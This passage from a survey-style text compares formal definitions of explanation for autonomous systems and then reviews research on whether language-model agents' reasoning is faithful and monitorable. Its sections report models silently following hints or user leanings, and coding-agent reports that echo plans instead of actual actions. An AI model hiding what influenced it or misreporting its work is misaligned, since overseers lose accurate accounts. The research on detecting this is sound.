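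As in the train example, the verdict also depends on which variables the engineer includes. Suppose the software checks the sensor first and reads the stop button only if the sensor sends no signal. The engineer can add a variable for "the button triggered the brake", which is false on this run. If we hold it at false and undo the sensor signal, the cart keeps going. L alone is now a cause even in the 2015 version, and the operator's press is not part of any cause. Halpern argues that this is the right result, because including the mechanism suggests that the modeller cares about it.

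The abductive explanations are the same as before, because the cart still responds the same way to every combination of inputs. An investigator cannot use them to find out which signal the software acted on.

An engineer's modeling choices can also leave the braking without a cause. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that only endogenous variables can be causes or be changed in the imagined situation. If the engineer treats the operator as part of the environment, O cannot be a cause. L cannot be one either, because it makes no difference while the button stays pressed.

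| Test | Sensor alone | Stop press alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no | no | yes |
| Minimal abductive explanation | yes | yes | no |
| Minimal contrastive example | no | no | yes |
| Actual cause, 2005 version | yes | yes | no |
| Actual cause, 2015 version | only part of one | only part of one | yes |
| Actual cause, 2015 version, sensor checked first | yes | no | no |

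Where the last column has a "no", the pair fails only because it is not minimal.

### One lamp or two?

We find the temporal cause by treating the sensor and the operator as agents with actions L and O, and allowing both actions to change. The table lists what could have happened at the braking step and whether each possibility belongs to the cause on each of the three runs where the cart brakes.

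| Actions at that step | Both happened | Only the sensor fired | Only the operator pressed stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and O | in the cause | in the cause | in the cause |
| only L | in the cause | in the cause | not in it |
| only O | in the cause | not in it | in the cause |
| neither | not in it | not in it | not in it |
| **Temporal cause** | **L or O** | **L** | **O** |

When only the sensor fired, pressing the stop button instead would also have stopped the cart. That alternative is not in the cause because it requires both silencing the sensor and pressing the button, and silencing the sensor alone would have let the cart keep going.

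If the cart has a lamp that lights up when the sensor fires, the bystander can see both the lamp and the braking. When the lamp is lit, she cannot tell whether the operator also pressed stop, so the cause could be "L or O" or just "L". She therefore does not know the temporal cause, even though she knows that the sensor fired and "the sensor fired" is a valid abductive explanation in either case. When the cart brakes with the lamp off, she does know the cause, because only the operator could have stopped it.

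No single on/off lamp could distinguish the three braking runs, because they have three different causes and one lamp can give only two signals. Adding a second lamp for the stop button distinguishes all three, and the cart then meets the external requirement for the bystander.

Whether she needs the second lamp depends on what counts as the explanans. Consider a weaker requirement based on abductive explanations:

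- always (brake → (K L or K O)), where K means "the bystander knows that".

One lamp is enough for this. If it is lit, she knows the sensor fired, and if it is dark, she knows the operator pressed stop. The requirement still concerns her knowledge, and Finkbeiner and colleagues say their approach may also work with other kinds of explanans. With one lamp, she still can't tell whether the cart would have braked if the sensor had failed. That seems to be more than most people are asking with "Why did it brake?", but someone worried about the sensor needs to know it.

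The second lamp also matters under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of explanation. Once the bystander sees the sensor lamp, she already knows L, so L stops being an explanation for her. The operator's press would still be one, since she doesn't know whether it happened and it would be a cause if it had. Under the 2016 revision, L remains an explanation after she has seen the lamp. In the version given in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), part of an explanation only has to belong to an actual cause, possibly together with other facts. L meets this condition in both of the runs she considers possible, and it always produces braking.

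### The bystander and the operator

Because the bystander controls nothing, she meets the internal requirement trivially, like the driver who could not affect the route. This holds with two lamps, one or none.

The internal requirement holds only because she can see the cart. If she stood behind a wall, she could not rule out runs without braking, on which the cause is the empty set, and the requirement would fail. Finkbeiner and Siber's counterfactual version, also abbreviated to ICE, fails wherever she stands, so whether a cart "meets ICE" for her can depend on which definition is used.

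For the operator, the internal requirement is a real test. Suppose the operator sees the braking and knows whether they pressed stop:

| Observer | Display | Internal | External | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | no lamps | met | not met | not met |
| Bystander | sensor lamp | met | not met | not met |
| Bystander | both lamps | met | met | met |
| Operator | no lamps | not met | met | not met |
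| Operator | sensor lamp | met | met | met |

Without a lamp, an operator who pressed stop does not know whether the press mattered. If the sensor also fired, nothing the operator did made a difference; otherwise, the press was the cause. The external requirement is still met, because the sensor can't change the outcome once the operator has pressed stop, and it must have fired if the operator has not. With the sensor lamp, the operator can also tell whether the press mattered. The same display therefore makes the cart fully explainable to the operator but leaves the bystander unsure.

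### Goals, expectations and understanding

A goal-based explanation depends on how the programmer arranged the cart's plans. Suppose the goal of stopping safely has two options, "respond to an obstacle" and "respond to the operator", and the program tries the obstacle option first. Under Winikoff's definition, the full explanation is that the cart wanted to respond to an obstacle, believed that the sensor had fired, and preferred this option to responding to the operator. The explanation reflects the operator's press only in that inferred preference. If only the sensor had fired, the explanation would include the belief that nobody had pressed stop instead of the preference.

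Model reconciliation gives a different result for each user. Someone who knows of neither event may think braking wastes time. Telling her about either event makes braking look like the best plan, so there are two minimal explanations. A visitor who saw the operator press stop needs no explanation, because braking already looks right to him. But he does not know the temporal cause unless he can also see a sensor lamp.

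Under the understanding-based definitions, whether the single lamp counts as an explanation depends on how understanding is measured. A bystander who sees only that lamp can answer "Did the sensor fire?", but whenever it is lit she can only guess at "Would the cart have braked without the sensor?" By picking the test question, the designer in effect chooses between the abductive explanation and the temporal cause. Under the weaker wording that Leue and colleagues first propose, the single lamp would probably pass with little testing.

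### Properties that cannot be combined

One might hope for a better definition that keeps the advantages of all of these. Some published results rule this out for certain combinations of properties. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022), Amgoud and Ben-Naim state ten axioms for programs that explain why a classifier makes a given decision in general, as opposed to on one occasion. Three of the axioms cannot all hold:

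- **Success:** every question gets at least one reason.
- **Explainability:** no reason is empty.
- **Coreness:** a reason contains only feature values that are present in every case with that decision.

The cart example proves this. The sensor is silent in one of the braking cases and the stop button is unpressed in another, so no value is present in all of them. A program that satisfies coreness can therefore give only an empty reason for braking, or none. It can give a non-empty reason why the cart keeps going, because the cart does so only when the sensor is silent and nobody presses stop, and both values are core.

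Coreness also conflicts with exhaustivity, the axiom that every relevant value must appear in some reason. The sensor signal is relevant to braking because it can change the decision, but it is not core.

Without coreness, the other nine axioms are compatible, and the program that returns all minimal sufficient reasons satisfies them. For braking, these are {L} and {O}. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that it is the only program to satisfy four of the axioms together:

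- Reasons contain nothing unnecessary.
- Each reason occurs in some case with that decision.
- Every such case contains at least one of the reasons.
- Reasons for different decisions never apply to the same case.

This is a good argument for sufficient reasons, but it applies to the complete list. If the manufacturer reports only {L}, the third condition fails, because {L} doesn't explain the braking when only the operator presses stop.

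For individual decisions, *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* finds that an explanation function can satisfy all seven properties the paper considers desirable. By contrast, Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine axioms and seven combinations of them that no explanation method can satisfy together. One of these combinations requires that an explanation always exists, that it mentions only values different from the actual ones, and that those values guarantee a different decision whatever the other inputs are.

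Suppose only the sensor fired. "If the sensor had been silent, the cart would have kept going" is true, but a silent sensor does not guarantee that the cart keeps going, because somebody might press stop. To get the guarantee, we have to add "and nobody presses stop", which is not a change because nobody pressed it. So no statement about the cart can both guarantee the outcome and mention only changes. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing programs for counterfactual explanations do not provide this guarantee. A technician who disables the sensor after reading such an explanation may therefore be surprised when the cart brakes again.

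Further conflicts arise when a program bases its explanations on only a sample of cases. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) finds that leaving out unnecessary information is then incompatible with most of the key axioms. Suppose the cart's log contains one run with both signals, in which it braked, and one with neither, in which it kept going. In this log, L is sufficient for braking and an unpressed button is sufficient for keeping going. If the sensor fires and nobody presses stop, these two reasons support opposite decisions. Amgoud and Ben-Naim report that the popular programs LIME and Anchors can produce incoherent reasons like these.

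All these axioms concern how inputs lead to decisions. They include nothing about what a bystander can see, so they cannot settle whether the cart needs one lamp or two. The definitions differ on that and several other points:

| Definition | Explanans | Depends on the explainee? | Only one answer? | Treatment of time | Model needed | What a successful check proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
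| Understanding-based | any information that helps | yes | no | timing can be a separate requirement | none, but it needs a test with users | the people tested understood |
| Actual cause | events | no | not always | only through the choice of variables | structural equations | the events made the difference on this run |
| Halpern and Pearl's explanation (2005) | a possible cause that is news | yes | not always | only through the choice of variables | structural equations and the contexts the explainee considers possible | the fact is a cause in every one of those contexts where it is true |
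| Abductive explanation | input values | no | not always | one decision or k steps | the agent's decision function, plus a transition relation for k steps | these values guarantee the choice |
| Contrastive example | inputs to alter | no | not always | one decision or k steps | as for abductive explanations | altering these inputs can change the choice |
| Temporal cause | a set of action sequences | only through whose actions may change | yes | any number of steps | transition system | which changes to the actions leave the outcome in place |
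| Goal-based | goals, beliefs and valuings | only through the foil | yes, for a given tree, run and question | order of actions in the plan | goal-plan tree | the answer matches the tree and the conditions on this run |
| Model reconciliation | corrections to the user's model | yes | not always | order of actions in the plan | the agent's and the user's planning models | the plan is optimal in the corrected model |
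| Causal explainability | a temporal cause that the observer knows | yes | yes | every step of every run | transition system and a list of what each agent observes | the observer always has enough information to know the cause |

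## Can agents built on language models meet these definitions?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as web search or a command line, and let it choose which to use next. A navigation assistant built this way might look up traffic reports, find an accident message, write a few paragraphs of reasoning and send the car on a detour.

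An engineer can't apply most of the definitions directly to this assistant. Its inputs can be any text, so a model checker has no small finite model to search. Its network is far larger than the controllers for which researchers have computed abductive explanations. Nobody has written down its causal equations or a tree of its goals. The assistant can explain itself in plain English, but the same model generates the explanation, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what caused the detour.

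Researchers therefore test weaker properties. Some change the agent's input or its reasoning and observe the effect on its behaviour, while others change values inside the network.

### Does the agent mention what changed its decision?

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which a model's stated steps correspond to its actual reasoning mechanisms. Those mechanisms are hard to interpret, so researchers need something easier to test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares two prompts. On prompt X the model makes decision Y. Adding a single factor Δ gives prompt X′, on which the model makes decision Y′ and gives explanation Z′. The explanation is faithful with respect to Δ if it meets this condition:

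- Z′ mentions Δ if and only if Y′ differs from Y.

The explanation has to mention the accident if adding the accident message changes the assistant's route, and must leave it out otherwise.

This is the but-for test plus a requirement to report the result, so it has the same problem with backup causes. If the prompt also lists a road closure that would cause the detour by itself, an explanation that mentions the accident counts as unfaithful. Yet the message about the accident is an abductive explanation of the detour and an actual cause under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition.

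Another problem is that a model can give different answers to the same prompt by chance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) run each version of a prompt 30 times and estimate the effect as p₁ − p₀, the rate of the behaviour with the added factor minus the rate without it. Even if the true effect is zero, about half of these estimates come out positive. They therefore use some of the runs to select cases with a real effect and the rest to measure it. One training run at OpenAI had seemed to make the model's reasoning less informative, but with this method they found that the apparent drop was mostly noise.

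### Tests with hints

Laboratories usually test faithfulness with hints. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, acknowledged the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Training a model to reason seems to help. In a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without such training.

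Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found that they acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three automatic classifiers judged the same 10,276 reasoning texts, and their overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a Redwood Research project, tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and shows how such differences arise. In one transcript, R1 worked through a contract law question, mentioned that the prompt's metadata gave the answer as B, and wrote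 "so I should align with that". One judge model's verdict was that the answer depended on the metadata, while another's was that the legal argument would have led to B anyway. These verdicts differ on actual causation in a case with two possible causes, as with the cart's sensor and stop button.

The Redwood project also found that all thirty models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 points. Part of the gap is due to chance, since a model that switches to the correct answer may have solved the question on its second attempt. The gap fell to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes solved without the hint.

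### Agents that use tools

An agent often gets decisive information from a tool, as the navigation assistant does. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of information matters. They gave 15 models tasks, such as one about a county vote on resettling refugees, and put the same evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

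Gema and colleagues then counted how often the decision to tailor the answer appeared in the reasoning for answers that followed the user's leaning. For all 15 models, it appeared less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Gema and colleagues calculate how often a model follows a leaning silently by multiplying the share of answers that follow it by the share of those answers whose reasoning omits the decision. For example, if half the answers follow the leaning and the decision appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, the model follows the leaning silently in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of all answers.

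The researchers wrote the tool calls, so no model looked up the user's leanings on its own. The measure also doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer. But the result is in the same direction for every model, which is a bad sign for anyone who relies on an agent's reasoning to find out which email or web page influenced it.

Developers who use coding agents often read only the final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such reports with the logs of tool calls in real sessions, most of them with Claude Code. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Such omissions may be reasonable, since few developers want to hear about every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. The paper draws no conclusion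 about how many claims in the reports were false, because the language model used to check them accepted 37 of 63 claims that hand coding had found unsupported.

### Does the reasoning produce the action?

An explanation can mention the right factor and still have played no part in the decision. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) defines mechanistic faithfulness for models that turn camera images into movements. A model is mechanistically faithful if its stated reasoning steps are causal mediators of the action, meaning that the input affects the action through them. To test this, researchers have to change the reasoning while keeping the input the same.

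Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model. Their agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid, and it writes out its reasoning before each move. They combined the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move, then made the model choose immediately. On average, the model gave 60% to 67% probability to the move that the substituted reasoning had originally ended in, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that grid.

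A single sentence could have a similar effect. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a statement that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%. It still switched in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

So the written reasoning does influence the action. However, a sentence that names a move is close to an instruction, so its effect doesn't show that the model's own written reasons produce its moves. When nobody interfered with the reasoning, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. A reader could easily mistake considerations from the second half for reasons that decided the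 move.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) runs a stricter test on tool calls. It replaces an intermediate result, such as a list of true and false values, and checks whether the model passes the new version to the tool. The tool does the rest of the computation, so if the model passes anything else, it has ignored or overridden the result it was supposed to use.

Reasoning can also lead to an action without supporting it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents built on three models play poker. When the agents had to state their decision on a labelled line, their actions contradicted it in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. A program that guessed the decision from free text had found contradictions in 22% and 26% of cases for two of the models, mainly because players' reasoning mentions several possible moves in passing.

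The least reliable step was from the stated reasons to the decision. In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% and restated a rule that required a raise, but then only called. About a third of its classifiable errors were of this kind, and 99.5% of those were too cautious. In Winikoff's definition, an agent's beliefs and preferences explain an action because the program uses them to select it. Haiku's stated beliefs and rule would have led to a different action, so its explanation seems to leave out a preference for caution.

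### Checking causes by running the agent again

An investigator can test a possible cause directly instead of trusting the agent's account. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies a but-for test to failures of tool-using agents. It restores the state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action, and runs the agent from there five times. It then does the same with the original action as a control, because the agent might have succeeded on another attempt anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so if the agent succeeds four times with the replacement and once with the original, the score is 60 percentage points.

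This test identifies an action that led to the failure, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose that action. It also requires an environment that can be replayed exactly. Like any but-for test, it can miss a mistake when something else would have caused the failure anyway.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) builds such tests into the explanation. A tool may supply a claim as evidence only if running the explained model can settle whether the claim is true. For the navigation assistant, one such claim would be "without the accident message, I would have stayed on the freeway". If verified, the claim gives the driver a contrastive example, but verifying it would take many runs if the assistant's answers vary. A verified claim also doesn't guarantee that the accident message would lead to a detour in other circumstances.

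### What can an observer work out?

For definitions based on the observer's knowledge, the nearest substitute is monitorability, a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is often another language model, and the property might be whether the agent relied on a hint or cheated on a coding task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, some with tools. In almost every setting, monitors given the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors given only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning generally made the agent easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

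Guan and colleagues argue that full faithfulness is stricter than necessary and may be impossible to measure. A model that leaves "2 × 2 = 4" out of a long multiplication is not fully faithful, but a monitor able to supply this fact can still follow the calculation. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, an explanation similarly leaves out what the explainee already knows.

Monitorability is still much weaker than knowledge, because a monitor only has to be right often enough on the test cases, while knowledge requires being right on every run that looks the same to the observer. The result also depends on what each observer sees, as with the blind and public auctions. According to the Redwood project, many recent models show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, so an agent can be more explainable to its developer than to its users. Even seeing the full reasoning doesn't always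 help. Gema and colleagues found that when the evidence of a user's leanings came from a tool, the chain of thought gave one of their two monitors no detectable benefit.

Explanations from language models also appear to be useful despite their gaps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict how the first will answer a related question. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested. This is close to a test of understanding, except that the explainee is a program instead of a human.

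### An interchange intervention, step by step

Researchers can also test whether the network's internal computation carries out a simpler causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory. Its main tool is the interchange intervention, which copies internal values from one run into another. The simpler model explains the network if both respond the same way to matching interventions.

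Suppose a language model controls the warehouse cart by reading short status reports. An engineer thinks it first works out whether there is a reason to stop. Call this variable V, which is 1 if the sensor fired or the operator pressed stop. The model then brakes if V = 1 and the cart is moving. The engineer also suspects that a particular group of activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads, stores V. One test has four steps:

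1. Run the network on a source report in which the sensor fires but the cart is stationary. V is 1, and the cart has no need to brake. Record the activations.
2. Run it on a base report in which the cart is moving and there are no signals. V is 0, and the cart doesn't brake.
3. In the simple model, repeat the base case with V set to 1. The prediction is now "brake".
4. In the network, repeat the base run with the recorded activations copied in, and see whether it brakes.

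Neither original run involved braking, so if the network brakes now, the activations probably carry a reason to stop. But they might carry only the sensor signal, with the network handling the stop button elsewhere. Such a network would brake in exactly the same situations, and only further interventions could reveal the difference:

| Base report | Source report | Simple model | If the activations store V | If they store only the sensor signal |
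|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving, no signals | stationary, sensor fired | brake | brake | brake |
| moving, no signals | stationary, stop pressed | brake | brake | no brake |
| moving, stop pressed | stationary, no signals | no brake | no brake | brake |

The exact definition in *Parasite Features* (2026) requires the network and the simple model to agree on every pair of source and base. Researchers usually report the share of pairs on which the two agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that anything below 100% means the simple model is only an approximation. But a high score can be misleading. The cart's eight possible situations give 64 pairs, and the network that stores only the sensor signal still agrees with the engineer's hypothesis on 56 of them, or 87.5%.

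An exact match would supply the causal model that Halpern and Pearl's definitions require, so one could apply the clauses of actual cause to it. However, nobody can test every pair when the text is open-ended.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map to translate activations into variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. Allowing only linear maps makes the test more meaningful only if the network stores its variables linearly.

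Okcu and colleagues' results show how hard it is to find the right activations in an agent. They copied all the activations at up to 12 of the last reasoning tokens from one decision to another. At the best layer they tested, this redirected the agent to the other decision's move in 20.8% of pairs. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Yet a separate program could use these activations to predict fairly well how settled the agent's choice was. Reading information from a network therefore doesn't show that the information controls the action at that point.

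*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies interchange interventions to a model's stated reasoning. The test changes a stated step, predicts the resulting answer, and copies the changed step's activations into the original run. The step passes only if the answer changes to the predicted one, so disrupting the model doesn't count. On synthetic tasks, the stronger of two models passed more consistently. As the tasks got harder, the weaker model's reasoning became more like narration, with less influence on the answer.

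### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to produce some behaviour. To test one, researchers usually fix the rest of the network at constant values, such as zero, and check on a sample of inputs that the output stays about the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. A circuit is input-robust if it meets this condition:

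- For every input in a chosen region, the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most δ.

A neural-network verifier checks the condition by running the circuit and the full network side by side on the same input. In a second version of the guarantee, the rest of the network may take any values it could reach on inputs from the region, instead of constants. Hadad and colleagues compared circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof on four image networks:

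| Images | Robust, by sampling | Robust, by proof | Time, by sampling | Time, by proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiways | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, which is a reason to distrust language-model circuits that researchers have tested only on examples.

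A guaranteed circuit resembles an abductive explanation made of network parts instead of inputs, and it need not be unique either. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂ that always outputs x₂. One part computes x₂ directly, a second computes x₁, and a third computes "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1". Applying the same "exactly one" operation to the outputs of the second and third parts also gives x₂. The first part alone is therefore a circuit, and so are the other two together. Neither circuit has an unnecessary part, but the first doesn't use x₁, while the second uses it and cancels it out.

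Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited in handling state-of-the-art models, so these guarantees are not yet available for an agent like the navigation assistant. Their regions also cover only small numerical changes to given inputs, so, as with VeriX, the guarantee would not cover an input with the accident message removed.

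## Which definition suits which task in a safety-critical system?

Engineers can avoid some of the problems with language-model agents by not using a large network for the important decisions. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a robot design in which a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and neural networks do narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images. The paper does not describe a working robot.

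Its example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste in steel drums. The rover takes a radiation reading at each waypoint, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation if it can.

### What the rover can explain

The design pairs the BDI agent with a second program, the Explainer. All of the rover's information passes through these two programs or is copied to them. The Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent derived from the data, the plan the agent chose and the event that triggered the plan.

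Suppose the rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when the agent interprets its sensor data as showing an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks "Why C instead of B?", the Explainer can answer that the sensors showed an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could also show a picture of the obstacle for the operator to check. This explains why the rover did not continue to B, but not why it chose C over another waypoint. Under Winikoff's definition, the explanation would also include a preference for C if other options were available.

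The Explainer can also answer questions about things the rover has not tried to do. If an inspector asks "Why can't you go to waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum, the Explainer makes the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out and reports what blocked it. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest testing every safety rule this way in simulation before the first field test. However, each dry run covers only one instruction under one set of beliefs, so the agent might accept X if the map showed the drum in the wrong place.

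Perception remains hard to explain. If a neural network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the stored data includes the image and the false belief, but not what in the image led to the belief. An abductive explanation could identify a set of pixels that was enough to produce the network's answer, but such explanations often include hundreds of pixels, and their guarantees usually cover only small changes to the image.

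### Matching definitions to people

| Person | Question about the system | Definitions that fit | Definitions that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator during a run | Why is it going to C, and can I send it back to B? | contrastive explanation, model reconciliation, goals | complete lists of causes or inputs |
| Investigator after an accident | What made it hit the drum? | actual cause, temporal cause | model reconciliation, goals alone |
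| Certifier before release | Will operators always have enough information to know why? | causal explainability, plus abductive explanations for small networks | any definition that judges one explanation at a time |
| Person affected by a decision | Why did you reject me, and was that lawful? | actual cause, or all minimal sufficient reasons | one sufficient reason, or only the changes a person could make |

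The table omits understanding-based definitions because they apply to all four people. Whichever explanans an engineer chooses, only a test can show whether the person understands it.

### The operator during a run

An operator may have only seconds to read an explanation. Luckcuck and colleagues note that a less detailed answer may be better in an emergency, and that too much detail can delay an operator's decisions even in normal conditions. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition helps by leaving out what the operator already knows, and a contrastive question narrows the answer further. Model reconciliation is useful when the rover's route looks wrong only because the operator's map is out of date.

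There is little evidence on which explanations people prefer. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the agent's goal. In the smaller study, some actions were better explained by the conditions that made them possible. The larger study suggests that participants may have liked the goal-based explanations because they were longer and more detailed.

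A short answer can also mislead an operator who is about to act on it. Suppose the route to B also crosses an area of high radiation, which alone would make the rover avoid it. "There is an obstacle in the way" is still a minimal abductive explanation, but if the operator sends another robot to clear the obstacle, the rover still won't go to B. One sufficient reason may be enough for somebody who is only watching the rover, but an operator who wants to change what it does needs the contrastive example, which lists both the obstacle and the radiation because both have to change.

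Schwammberger points out that an explanation model with too much information takes longer to search, which slows the software's answers, while one with too little leaves some events unexplained.

### The investigator after an accident

Suppose the rover knocks over a drum. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) distinguishes between an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous action and one that does so unknowingly because its beliefs about the world are wrong. The rover's stored beliefs would help an investigator tell which happened. If the rover believed the drum was 10 centimetres away and drove on, there is a fault in its plans or in how it selects them. If it believed the drum was two metres away, the fault is probably in the sensors, the map or the network that interpreted the images.

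A goal-based explanation stops at the false belief. Actual causation lets the investigator continue, for example by replaying the run in simulation with the correct distance to see whether the rover still hits the drum. The causal model should include the mechanism by which the software responded, because without it the model may not show which of two signals the rover acted on. A temporal cause can help the investigator find out whether something else would have caused the collision anyway.

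Model reconciliation is a poor choice for finding out why the software chose a route, because correcting a person's model can make the route look sensible even if the corrected fact didn't influence the choice. Identifying sufficient inputs is not enough on its own either, because a backup signal can be sufficient even if the software didn't use it.

All of this requires records. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" to be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and to keep the data for a year. The regulation does not specify which data to record, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer would have to include an agent's beliefs. The data is only for showing a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation, so an injured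 worker could not use this clause to get it.

Restricting access also makes sense because detailed explanations can be a security risk. Anyone who could ask the rover "Why can't you go there?" about hundreds of locations could work out where the drums are and how close the rover may get to them. The auction experiments showed a similar conflict between explanation and privacy. One solution is to give each person only the explanations their task requires. For the rover, the operator could see the reasons for the current route, while only inspectors could request dry runs and only investigators could read the full record.

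### The certifier before release

A certifier has to judge runs that have not happened yet, and good explanations during testing do not guarantee that one will be available on the next run. The requirements of Finkbeiner and colleagues suit this task because they cover every run of the model. Abductive explanations can add guarantees about individual networks. For example, they could show that a small steering controller stops when one distance reading has a particular value, whatever its other inputs are.

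The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the component. Fisher and colleagues argue that verification is feasible for the agent because it rarely bases decisions on exact sensor values. Other software sends it on/off alerts when a value crosses a threshold, and a model checker can explore the resulting choices exhaustively. They recommend mathematical analysis and simulation tests for continuous control, such as steering, and tests in real environments for the hardware. The rover's design therefore allows strong guarantees about its high-level decisions but much weaker ones about the networks that supply its beliefs.

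### From the verified program to the machine in the store

Model checking usually requires a separate model of the program, which may differ from the program. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend AJPF, a tool that avoids this problem for agents written in the BDI language Gwendolen. It runs the agent's actual program through every possible execution and checks each one against the requirement.

Even so, the agent's beliefs may not match the world. They suggest checking, among other properties, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. If its wheels slipped, the rover could meet this requirement while standing a metre short of B. Asked why it took a reading there, the Explainer would answer that the rover had reached B. That answer would report the agent's reasoning correctly but the rover's location incorrectly.

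Fisher and colleagues accept this limit, since nobody can build a perfect model of the real world. They check the agent in an unrestricted environment, where any input is possible, and show that it never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. Engineers can then add separate statements about the environment to draw conclusions about the whole system. For example, if the agent never drives towards an obstacle it believes is there, and the camera detects every obstacle wider than 10 centimetres in time, the rover will not choose to drive into such an obstacle. A model checker can verify the first statement, but the second needs evidence from the real camera in conditions like those in the store.

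The machine in the field may also run a different software version from the one that passed verification. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after a machine goes on sale to be kept for five years after each upload. An authority can use the log to check whether the verification results apply to the version that was running.

### A person affected by a decision

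The company that runs the store might also use AI to decide whom to hire. A rejected applicant needs an explanation that helps them judge whether to object. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, BEUC (2026) argues on behalf of European consumer organisations that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

An explanation that reports only changes the applicant could make is unsuitable because it could hide discrimination. A single sufficient reason is also unsuitable because the company could pick the one that looks best. An actual cause or a complete list of minimal reasons gives the company less room to choose.

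Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation in such cases. In the European Commission's current text, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not define "main elements", set a deadline or provide a test for clarity. A deployer could plausibly argue that giving one sufficient reason meets the requirement.

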